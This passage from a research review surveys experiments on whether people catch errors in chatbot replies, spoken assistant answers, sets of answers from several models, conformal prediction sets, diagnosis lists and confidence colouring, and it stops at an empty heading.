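Other comparisons of chatbots with search engines have found no overall difference in accuracy. In *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang and colleagues, 2025), people used both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. According to the summary by Yazan and colleagues, they performed about equally well with both, but felt more successful and put in less effort with chat. In *A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), people used either Google or ChatGPT to pick the best of several options. Those who used ChatGPT visited fewer websites and did no worse.

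These results are compatible with poor error detection if the chatbot was right most of the time. If one in twenty of the car comparisons had been like the hard pair and the rest like the easy ones, the accuracy rates that Spatharioti and colleagues measured would give averages of about 93% with the GPT-3.5 tool and 92% with the search engine. These averages are nearly the same, even though people with the tool were right only half as often on the hard pair.

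A chatbot can also make up for missed errors by helping people with questions they would otherwise get wrong. In the video experiment, a helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among people who hadn't watched the relevant part. In an average score, gains like these can cancel out the losses from false replies.

People can reach the same average through very different behaviour. Khodakov's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs*, reports that in the Bing experiment people checked no source beyond the reply in 53% of their chat searches. In those searches, they could catch an error only if they already knew better or the reply looked wrong.

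In Khodakov's own experiment, 28 students used either Grok 4.3 or the search engine DuckDuckGo. The first task was to trace a former student and answer questions about that person's thesis. Students with Grok visited an average of 1.6 outside websites, compared with 8.5 for the others. Both tasks were so hard that almost nobody in either group got anything right, so the equal accuracy doesn't show whether the tools are equally reliable. But the students with Grok were clearly more satisfied. They gave their ratings without being told whether their answers were correct, and someone who asks a chatbot about melatonin isn't told either.

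Equal accuracy can also mean that people failed to benefit from good replies. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review an experiment in which members of the public used models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do about them. The models did well alone, but people who used them did no better than people who relied on their ordinary resources. Some of the errors must have arisen in the exchange between person and model, as when car buyers got different replies by wording the same question differently. People may have accepted bad advice, rejected good advice or failed to get good advice from the model.

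Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether people doubt a reply, check it, and act on it. Nearly all the studies in their review measured whether people acted on a reply, and far fewer measured doubt or checking. For chatbots that organizations offer to customers, patients or staff, they conclude that researchers have yet to show that people scrutinize replies less than search results. An experiment to test this would have to put the same false claim in a chat reply and in a ranked list, and record who noticed it.

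## Does hearing an answer make its errors harder to catch?

A chat reply stays on the screen, but listeners have to rely on their memory of a spoken one, so speech changes what people can check even if the wording is the same.

### What a listener has to do without

Suppose a reply about melatonin recommends one dose in its first sentence and later describes trials of a dose ten times as large. A reader who senses a mismatch can look back at the first figure, but a listener must remember it. Sonja Utz, who studies digital communication in Tübingen, gives this as one reason to be careful with spoken answers. Another is that people treat spoken answers like conversation, where they assume what they hear is true and don't ask for its source.

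A reader can also skip to the part about dose and look back at the website's name, while a listener hears the name once, if at all. Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, cite a 2021 audit of Amazon's Alexa in which most responses had no identifiable source.

Reading out a whole list would give listeners the alternatives, but it would be slow. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, a 30-word answer takes 12 seconds and ten search results of 40 words each take almost three minutes. To compare the first result with the seventh, the listener would have to remember the first for more than a minute and a half. This is probably why smart speakers usually give one result, which leaves users more dependent on the algorithm that chose it.

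Three short answers would take much less time, but listeners might not give them equal attention. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey, mentions a possible bias towards the first and last results an assistant reads out, depending on whether the question has one part or several. A traveller who hears "yes", "only across many time zones" and "no clear benefit" might forget the middle one. There is little evidence on this, and *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) called order effects in voice search an open challenge.

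Speech is the only practical format for some people, because they can't see a screen, have trouble reading or are driving. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) notes that sighted people can find voice-only information harder to understand than people with visual impairments do. Practice may explain this, so experiments on sighted volunteers may overstate the difficulty for experienced listeners.

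### The same words, read or heard

Gaiser and Utz ran two experiments with 399 and 398 people in Germany. Each person received six answers from a fictional service called Yoursearch. One group read them as search results, one at a time, and the other heard the same words in Alexa's voice. Half the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was.

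False information lowered the average rating by 0.57 points among readers and 0.36 among listeners in the first experiment, according to the paper's regression estimates. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the drops were 0.50 and 0.31. Both times, listeners marked down false answers by over a third less than readers did.

In the first experiment, readers rated the false answers 5.16 out of 7 on average and listeners rated them 5.48, which suggests that many people missed the errors in both formats. These ratings can't be converted into detection rates because nobody had to accept or reject an answer.

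The researchers also varied whether each answer named a reputable source, a less reputable one or none. A less reputable source lowered credibility by similar amounts in text and speech, so people do notice a source they hear. In the first experiment, readers found an answer with no source about as credible as one with a less reputable source, while listeners found it as credible as one with a reputable source. In the second, listeners again didn't mark down answers without a source, and readers barely did. So it is uncertain whether leaving out the source lowers credibility more in text than in speech.

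The readers saw only one result, so these experiments don't compare hearing one answer with reading many. They also changed two things at once, because spoken words disappear and a device that answers a question aloud seems more like a partner in conversation.

### Is it the voice or the conversation?

To separate the two, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) added a written conversation in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. They ran two preregistered experiments in Britain in 2023, with 556 and 666 participants, who read a static page that looked like Wikipedia, watched a video of ChatGPT typing out its answer, or watched a video of Alexa speaking. The information was identical in all three.

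The first experiment covered six topics, including appendicitis and the sinking of the Titanic. Each participant got three accurate answers and three with two to four errors, and the researchers swapped the two sets for different participants. Some errors were contradictions that people could catch without knowing the subject, such as a recommendation to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

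The table shows how well people's credibility ratings distinguished accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the format had no effect.

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice agent and static text | Worse with voice (p < 0.001) | Worse with voice (p = 0.008) |
| Voice agent and text agent | Worse with voice (p = 0.02) | No clear difference (p = 0.67) |
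| Text agent and static text | No clear difference (p = 0.21) | Worse with text agent (p = 0.03) |

Only the first row's result is the same in both experiments. The second row isolates the effect of voice, since both agents are conversational, and the third isolates the effect of conversation, since both formats are written. The first experiment suggests that voice makes errors harder to catch, while the second suggests that conversation does. Anderl and colleagues conclude that both contribute, which is plausible, but their data don't show how much each one matters. According to the abstract, people detected inaccuracies better with static text than with either agent, but for the text agent this was true in only one of the two experiments.

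A change of topics may explain some of the disagreement. The researchers dropped two topics from the second experiment, including the number of bones in the body. In the first experiment, people using either agent rated the inaccurate answer about bones slightly higher than the accurate one.

The effect was also small, with the format accounting for only 2 to 3% of the variation between people in how far they marked down inaccurate answers. About 7% of participants in each experiment admitted looking up the information, at similar rates in all three groups, and the researchers excluded them. The results therefore concern errors that people notice without looking anything up.

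In the second experiment, half of the participants got versions without the names or logos of ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia. This didn't noticeably change their average ratings or their ability to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so the products' reputations don't seem to explain the results. Participants also said they trusted online encyclopedias most, yet they found the same information more credible when a voice agent delivered it.

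Listeners reported about as much mental effort as readers and said the information was slightly harder to understand. They also enjoyed it less than people who watched the text agent, so ease and enjoyment can't explain their higher credibility ratings. People who used either agent felt more as though they were dealing with an intelligent being, and those who felt this more tended to give higher ratings. That link is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't vary the feeling independently.

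A fuller test would also have people listen to an encyclopedia page read aloud, without asking a question or using an assistant. *Listenability of Synthetic Speech* (Hjuler, Tran and Sitbon, 2026) reports a similar preliminary study, in which 47 people found model-written text as easy to listen to as text from Wikipedia. But the study measured effort and recall, not whether people noticed errors.

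### Newer voices

Few experiments have tested whether people catch errors in the voice modes of current models. One of the closest from 2026, Wang and Rieger's *From SERPs to Sound*, examines how search results and AI-generated podcasts together influence attitudes on controversial topics, not whether people notice errors.

More natural voices could make the problem worse. According to *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), pitch, pacing and emotion affect how credible the same words seem, and podcasts lack the warning labels that text feeds can put beside false claims. But users can now interrupt a voice assistant and ask where it got a figure. Participants in the experiments by Gaiser and Utz and by Anderl and colleagues couldn't do this because they only listened to recordings.

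Researchers also have no simple way to record what a listener attends to, whereas they can track people's eyes on a results page. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* proposes replacing eye tracking in voice search studies with electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity, but has only preliminary laboratory results.

### Medical advice from the assistants of 2018

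Rating an answer as credible is less risky than acting on it. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) asked 54 people to take medical problems to Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri and say what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist then judged the worst harm each plan could cause.

The experiment ended in February 2018, before these assistants used large language models, so its failure rates are out of date. Participants gave up or ran out of time on more than half of the 394 tasks. Of the 168 plans they settled on, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death.

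| | Alexa | Google Assistant | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed web pages on a screen | No | No | Yes |
| Tasks attempted | 136 | 129 | 129 |
| Tasks that ended in a plan | 11 | 57 | 100 |
| Potentially harmful plans | 2 | 20 | 27 |
| Harmful share of plans | 18% | 35% | 27% |

In one task, a participant had to imagine taking Xanax, a sedative for anxiety, and asked Google Assistant whether it could be mixed with melatonin. The assistant read out a passage that began with a warning that melatonin always interacts with Xanax and ended with a claim that the combination relieves even severe anxiety. The participant concluded, "I can take it together." A reader could have gone back to the warning, but the experiment had no written version, so it did not test whether readers would do so.

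Missed errors caused only part of the harm. The researchers analysed 44 harmful cases in detail and blamed the assistant alone for 13, the user alone for 20 and both for 11. Often the user left out an important detail, such as an allergy, and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. In one case, Google Assistant gave a correct answer that was too long to follow by ear, and the user acted on part of it.

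### Spoken warnings

An assistant can also add something to its answer that prompts people to doubt it. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, tested two such additions in 2020. Each of 32 people read four scripted medication questions aloud to simulated assistants and heard advice that would have been harmful to follow.

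Before giving the advice, the assistant repeated the question, either correctly or in a garbled form based on real speech-recognition mistakes. In half the conversations, it finished by saying that its information did not replace a doctor's advice.

Participants said they would follow the advice in 33 of the 64 conversations where the assistant repeated the question correctly and 21 of the 64 where it garbled the question. Based on the paper's test statistic, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive. A garbled repetition can reveal that the assistant misheard the question. But an assistant can also hear the question correctly and answer it wrongly, in which case a correct repetition may reassure people about the wrong answer.

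The disclaimer had a clearer effect. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 conversations that included it, compared with 4 of the 64 that didn't. Because all the advice was harmful, the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer made people better at detecting errors or just more cautious.

Warnings are also burdensome when spoken, because listeners can't skip them. One participant said the disclaimer made the advice more confusing by adding information, and others expected to stop taking the disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time.

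### Sending the alternatives to a screen

An assistant with a screen can speak one answer and display the others, so the user doesn't have to listen to a whole list. Siri similarly often showed a list of web pages in 2018. Participants trusted it more than the other two assistants, and some said this was because they could choose among the websites and see whether Siri had understood them.

Siri also led to the largest number of potentially harmful plans. The researchers attribute this to Siri giving people at least some information on most tasks. Such plans made up 27% of those people settled on with Siri and 35% with Google Assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistants also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the screen helped people catch errors.

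Seeing results on a screen did not protect users when the question was wrong. In one task, an elderly man grabbed his chest and fell down. Siri misheard the participant's description, so the participant asked instead what to do "if a guy falls down". The resulting web pages were about falls, and the participant planned to keep the man still and press a clean rag on any bleeding. The judges rated this plan as potentially fatal.

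Gaiser and Utz suggest that a smart speaker could always name its source, offer several answers or mention any contradictory answers before giving a result. They didn't test these ideas. The traveller would need only a couple of seconds to hear a sentence such as "Two of the five sources disagree." The speaker would say it only when the sources conflict, unlike a fixed disclaimer, and anyone not driving could then look at the screen to see why.

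## Does showing several AI answers help people reject wrong ones?

Disagreement between sources can expose an error only if the sources don't all make the same one. Showing several AI answers side by side can reveal such disagreement without a separate search.

### What disagreement can expose

Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a second model gives the same wrong answer to 6 of those 10. The two disagree on only 4 of the first model's errors. On the other 6, the user sees two matching answers and has more reason to believe them than if only one model had answered.

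Disagreement also causes false alarms. Suppose the second model gets 10 questions wrong too, including 4 that the first got right.

| | Second model agrees | Second model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| First model wrong (10 questions) | 6 | 4 |
| First model right (90 questions) | 86 | 4 |

Someone who rejected the first model's answer whenever the two models disagreed would have a detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of about 4%. This gives a d′ of about 1.45, far better than the roughly 0.5 in Yazan and colleagues' chatbot experiment. But a user who wants the right answer still has to choose between the models, and the second model is wrong in half of the eight disagreements.

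Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how many errors two models share. They apply it to models judging whether false claims are true, where two wrong verdicts are always the same verdict:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), both are wrong on 1 question in 100, so disagreement exposes 9 of the first model's 10 errors. For both to be wrong on 6 questions in 100, the correlation would have to be about 0.56.

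Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the written verdicts of 15 openly available models. If two models each had a 10% error rate, that correlation would mean they shared about 3 of every 10 errors each one made. The illustration with 6 shared errors is therefore pessimistic for models like these, though a particular pair could share that many.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

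*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

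These percentages exclude questions that only one of the two models got wrong. If the first model made 10 errors and the second model answered half of those questions correctly, a rate of 60% would mean 3 shared errors, not 6.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. On the first leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The models they studied are now old. If the link between accuracy and shared errors has held, current models may share a larger proportion of their errors, even though they make fewer.

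*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one of those questions all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. A user comparing all the models' answers to any of these seven questions would have seen at most one that differed.

More recent models show the same problem in a specialized subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. If their errors had been unrelated, a majority of 15 models would have been right about 98% of the time, even if each model was right only 75% of the time.

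On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a display of all their different answers would nearly always have included the right one. A list of every option in the exam would also include the right answer, but it wouldn't help the user at all.

Choosing models from different developers may help less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs within and across model families using probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, under the formula, shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. A more accurate second model may therefore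 be a better check than one that differs more from the first.

Users can also check a single model for contradictions by asking it about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. In tests of written verdicts, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one of the models accepted the false claim and rejected its true opposite.

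### Reading two or three replies

Even when AI answers conflict, readers have to use the conflict to reject the wrong ones. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They showed each person one, two or three passages based on replies GPT-3.5 wrote in September 2023. The correct passages named the United Kingdom and the wrong ones named Germany, with similar supporting details. Participants couldn't look anything up. They answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's ability.

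People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable, by about 0.16 standard deviations after adjustment for other differences. Average comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, but conflict raised them by about 0.13 standard deviations after the researchers adjusted for the share of correct passages and which passage came first. The benefit was clear with two passages but not with three.

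People also answered before reading, so we can see who changed their mind. The table combines the paper's counts for people whose first answer differed from the AI's. When three passages conflicted, the answer that two of them gave counts as the AI's.

| People who switched to the AI's answer | One passage, or all passages agreed | Two of three passages agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer right | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
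| AI's answer wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, nearly everyone followed them, including 18 of the 19 people who gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Conflict between the passages made people less likely to follow the majority, by 24 percentage points when the majority was right and 26 when it was wrong. People became more suspicious but showed no sign of getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The groups are small, and a drop as large as the 26-point one would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

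Three passages may have helped less than two did because three always have a majority. One participant who chose the wrong country felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages." With two conflicting passages, people had no majority to follow and had to find another reason for their choice.

Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate more accurate models. The advantage of two passages over one grew as the simulated accuracy approached 98%. At that accuracy, two answers would rarely conflict, so disagreement can't be the main source of the advantage. It may come from reading the same material twice, or it may be peculiar to an experiment with only one question.

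### Second opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested second opinions on a larger set of questions. In the first of three experiments, 428 people decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's verdicts, 15 of which were right. Some also saw a second verdict from someone who had judged the reviews earlier without the AI's help.

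Second opinions reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. With the advisers who agreed with the AI most often, overreliance fell by 12 points and underreliance rose by 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these changes would lower accuracy by one to two points, but the researchers found no significant change. By the same calculation, these second opinions would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of the reviews.

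That calculation depends on how accurate the advice was. Each review had only two possible verdicts, so an adviser who disagreed with a wrong AI verdict was right. We can therefore work out the advisers' accuracy from figures in the paper.

| Advisers | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Advisers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with AI most | 82% | 60% | 72% |
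| Agreed about half the time | 51% | 47% | 52% |
| Agreed least | 31% | 27% | 42% |

None of the three groups was as accurate as the AI, and one did worse than a coin toss. The experiment therefore tested the effect of mediocre or bad second opinions. A strong second model could have a better effect, provided it doesn't share the first model's errors.

However, people didn't use the advice well. When the best advisers disagreed with the AI, people relied on it less, and the drop was about as large when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Agreement didn't make people rely on the AI more, and it made them rely on the AI less when the AI was wrong. Lu and colleagues suspect that people used the amount of disagreement to judge the AI in general, without working out who was right about each review.

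In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI. The verdicts were the same human ones, relabeled, and the new label made little difference. The experiment shows how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, but it doesn't include the errors that two real models would share.

The third experiment let 336 people request a second opinion. Only about a third of those who had the option ever used it, and they asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong. Among 31 people who requested advice from the best advisers, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among people with similar backgrounds who didn't have the option, and underreliance did not clearly rise. This is promising, but the 31 chose to ask, and they may differ from the comparison group in ways that matching on background can't remove.

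Lu and colleagues suggest giving the reasons behind each opinion, which is also the idea behind debate between models. But reasons don't guarantee better judgement. Si and colleagues found that two-sided explanations helped people no more than plain source passages did.

### How a prediction set works

A list of answers can also come from a single model, with a length that depends on how sure the model is. The usual method for building such a list is *conformal prediction*. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version for questions with a fixed list of possible answers:

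1. Collect held-out cases, which are questions with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Score each case by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and choose a cut-off. For m cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the cut-off is the score in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 100 cases and 90% coverage, this is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the cut-off is the 91st smallest score.
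4. For a new question, score every possible answer in the same way and keep each one whose score is below the cut-off.

The method works because the right answer to a new question should score much like the right answers to the held-out ones. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the combined order, and in 91 of them it is no higher than the cut-off. Coverage is therefore just over 90% whether the model is good or bad, but a bad model produces longer lists.

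Suppose the cut-off is 0.75. A model gives the melatonin question probabilities of 0.62 for "yes, for most travellers", 0.30 for "yes, but only across many time zones" and 0.08 for "no clear benefit". The scores are 0.38, 0.70 and 0.92, so the traveller sees the first two answers, which are below the cut-off. If the model had given the first answer a probability of 0.95, the traveller would have seen only that one.

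The 90% is an average over many questions. If 80 of 100 questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 97.5% of the time, the sets for the 20 hard questions could contain it only 60% of the time and the average would still be 90%. A user who thought the set for a hard question had a 90% chance of containing the right answer would then be wrong. The guarantee fails if new questions differ from the held-out ones, as they might when a model trained on medical questions about adults starts to get questions about children.

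Straitouri and colleagues proposed making people choose from the set of answers shown, so that they wouldn't have to decide when to trust the model. In a simulation with photographs of ten kinds of object, this raised accuracy from about 95% to 99%, but a statistical model of people made the choices. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, then ran an experiment with 2,751 people and found that those who had to choose from the set did better than those who could go outside it. However, the restriction limits oversight, because someone who notices that the right answer is missing can't choose it.

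### When sets beat a single prediction

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested prediction sets on three tasks: recognizing objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set that was as likely as the list of three to include the correct answer.

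On all three tasks, people shown prediction sets were more accurate than people shown three answers. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for people shown three answers. The sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers. They helped most when they contained only one answer, which means much of the benefit came from dropping the alternatives when the model was confident.

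The experiment had no group that always saw a single prediction, but the model's own accuracy gives some idea of how well such a group could do. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67% of the time, and people who always accepted it would have been right more often than those who chose from the sets. The sets contained the right emotion about 92% of the time, but people picked a different one in at least a third of those cases. The model alone also did better than people with sets on the task with names, but not on the photographs.

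Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared prediction sets with a single prediction. They divided 600 people into four groups. One group saw no predictions, and the other three saw the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a prediction set. Each person labelled 16 images and could search through all 1,000 possible labels. Some images were ordinary photographs, while others had heavy distortions, such as blur, snow or frost, that the model hadn't seen in training.

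| Images | Model's top answer right | People with top answer | People with top ten | People with prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, easy for the model | 100% | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Ordinary, hard, sets of about 8 | 40% | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Distorted, hard, sets of about 30 | 0% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard, sets of about 91 | 10% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The last three columns show how often people chose the right label, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model. On easy images, the single answer was always right, so showing alternatives could only lead people to reject it. The single answer was usually wrong on hard images, while the sets contained the right label 90% of the time. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to distorted images, but the sets had become long enough to maintain their coverage.

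Sets are therefore most useful when a model is often wrong but still includes the right answer among its candidates, and when people can recognize that answer. With the distorted images, seeing a set instead of a single answer lowered people's accuracy by about 10 points on easy images and raised it by 10 to 28 points on hard ones. At those rates, sets would raise overall accuracy only if hard images made up at least a quarter to a half of the total. If a model is nearly always right, a single answer would give better results on average, even though people would miss more of the model's errors.

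This pattern is not visible in the overall averages. Across all images, people were right 63% of the time with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets. The displays also differed in that only the top answer and the top ten came with the model's probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against using any single experiment to decide which coverage level or method is best for people in general.

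### Lists of diagnoses

Doctors already consider several possible answers when they make a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and AI systems can now supply such a list. In a randomized simulation of primary care visits, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI suggestions and 75% with them. This result supports giving doctors suggestions, but the comparison group had no AI, so it doesn't show whether a list works better than a single diagnosis.

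Lists can also draw doctors toward the diagnoses on them, which helps or harms depending on whether the list is right. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), physicians read 16 written cases, with about two minutes for each, and some saw an AI's list of ten diagnoses. A later analysis of the 22 participants, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), found that those who saw the list gave more diagnoses that matched it. Senior physicians and those who distrusted AI were more reluctant to adopt its suggestions.

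Clinicians who get a single recommendation don't always accept it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's diagnosis and then decided again. The AI disagreed with their first diagnosis 499 times. They accepted its answer in 395 of those cases, and it was wrong in 16 of the 395. In another 33 cases, they rejected the AI's answer and their final diagnosis was correct.

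These counts imply that, when the clinicians initially disagreed with the AI, they rejected at least two thirds of its wrong answers and at most 16% of its right ones. They showed much better judgement than most web users did with a wrong snippet or chat reply. The clinicians had relevant training and had already committed to a diagnosis, so the result doesn't mean a single answer is a good format for everyone. They also missed errors that matched their own. Across all 1,300 assessments, 46 diagnoses went from right to wrong after the AI's advice, and 384 went from wrong to right.

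None of these studies compared clinicians who saw a ranked list with clinicians who saw only its first entry. For now, the best evidence on lists and single predictions comes from people labelling photographs, who have no medical training and no patient to examine.

### When choosing goes wrong

A list can mislead people when the right answer is missing. For the hardest distorted images in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model's top ten included the right label only 20% of the time. People shown that list were right 30% of the time, compared with 52% for people shown no predictions. They could have searched for other labels, but they probably assumed the right one was among the ten. When candidates differ, people can tell that some are wrong, but the differences don't show that all of them might be.

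People may also treat the first option as the default. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people understood less when the first passage was wrong, even though the number of correct passages was the same. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes 102,059 virtual doctor's visits in which clinicians saw an AI's list of possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis on the list in 84.2% of visits and the top one in 60.9%, so when they chose from the list, they picked the first entry about seven times in ten. Choosing it that often could be sound judgement if the AI usually ranked the right diagnosis first.

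A plausible wrong option can be more harmful than an absurd one. Models tend to make the same plausible mistakes, as the questions on Colombian law showed, so a mistake may appear several times in a set of answers and look like a consensus. Prediction sets also favor plausible options, because they leave out answers that the model rates as unlikely. Zhang and colleagues found that when people mislabeled hard ordinary images, the right label had been in the prediction set 60% of the time.

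Finally, comparing options takes time. People in Lu and colleagues' first experiment spent longer on each review when second opinions often conflicted with the AI. Prediction sets had no consistent effect on speed in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, perhaps because short sets saved some of the time that long ones added. When those researchers lengthened the sets for the emotion task from an average of 2.5 answers to 2.8, with a similar coverage target, accuracy fell from 59% to 57%. That drop could be due to chance, but a set of 91 labels takes much more work to compare. Someone who has only a minute to check a dose of melatonin is unlikely to weigh even ten answers with equal care, and may take the first.

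## Which additions to a single answer help people find its errors?

If people tend to take the first of several options, a designer may do better to show one answer and add something that helps people find its mistakes. Some products already include links to sources or notes that an answer is uncertain, and researchers have tried colouring doubtful text and making people think before they see an answer.

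The best additions would help people tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them doubt answers more. To distinguish these effects, researchers need results for both right and wrong answers, but several prominent experiments measured only trust or planted only wrong answers.

### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In the car-buying experiment, everyone who ended up with a wrong figure from the GPT-3.5 tool acted on it. Spatharioti and colleagues then ran a second experiment to see whether colour-coding could prevent this. They recruited 120 people to compare three pairs of cars using a tool built on the older GPT-3. A given query always produced the same text, but one group saw it plain, another saw low-confidence measurements in red, and a third also saw high-confidence measurements in green.

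The colours depended on token probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, such as a word or part of a number, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the tool gave a measurement as 47.2, the researchers looked up the probability of "47". The number turned red if that probability was 50% or less, and otherwise the researchers classed it as confident.

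The first two pairs were easy for the model, and all three groups did well on them. The third pair was hard.

| Third pair | No marking | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right car | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average number of queries | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Marking therefore helped when the tool was wrong and did no visible harm when it was right, which suggests a gain in sensitivity. The follow-up queries also suggest this. Among people who saw markings and began by asking the tool to compare both cars directly, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second pair, when the reply was right. On the third pair, 15 of 31 did. Only 2 of 19 people without markings followed up. People rated the marked versions slightly lower for reliability and experience, but those differences could be due to chance.

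Conditions in the experiment favoured marking, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair. Its mistakes therefore tended to come with low confidence, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. In ordinary use, a second query may repeat the mistake.

A 50% threshold also misses confident errors, because a token's probability measures how likely the model rates that piece of text, not whether the statement is true. If most of a model's training pages give a car's cargo space with the seats up, the model might give that figure a probability of 95% even when it's the wrong one for the question, and the tool would colour it green. A correct number can turn red if the model splits its probability among several ways of writing it. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities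 may not match how often a model is right, and that training a model on people's preferences can make the mismatch worse.

Suppose a tool marks 6 of 10 wrong answers and 9 of 90 right ones. Someone who rejects exactly the marked answers has a d′ of about 1.5, much higher than most results for chat replies. But the other four wrong answers are unmarked, and a reader who relies on the marks has less reason to question them.

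Colour can also make people generally distrustful. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults and asked how accurate, believable and trustworthy each one was. Trust fell when the page highlighted low-certainty text in orange, and fell less when it also highlighted high-certainty text in green. People clicked less on highlighted answers and spent less time on them, whereas the car buyers had asked more questions. Li and Aral's participants may have had little reason to investigate because they only had to give ratings, while the car buyers had a decision to get right.

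### Saying "I'm not sure"

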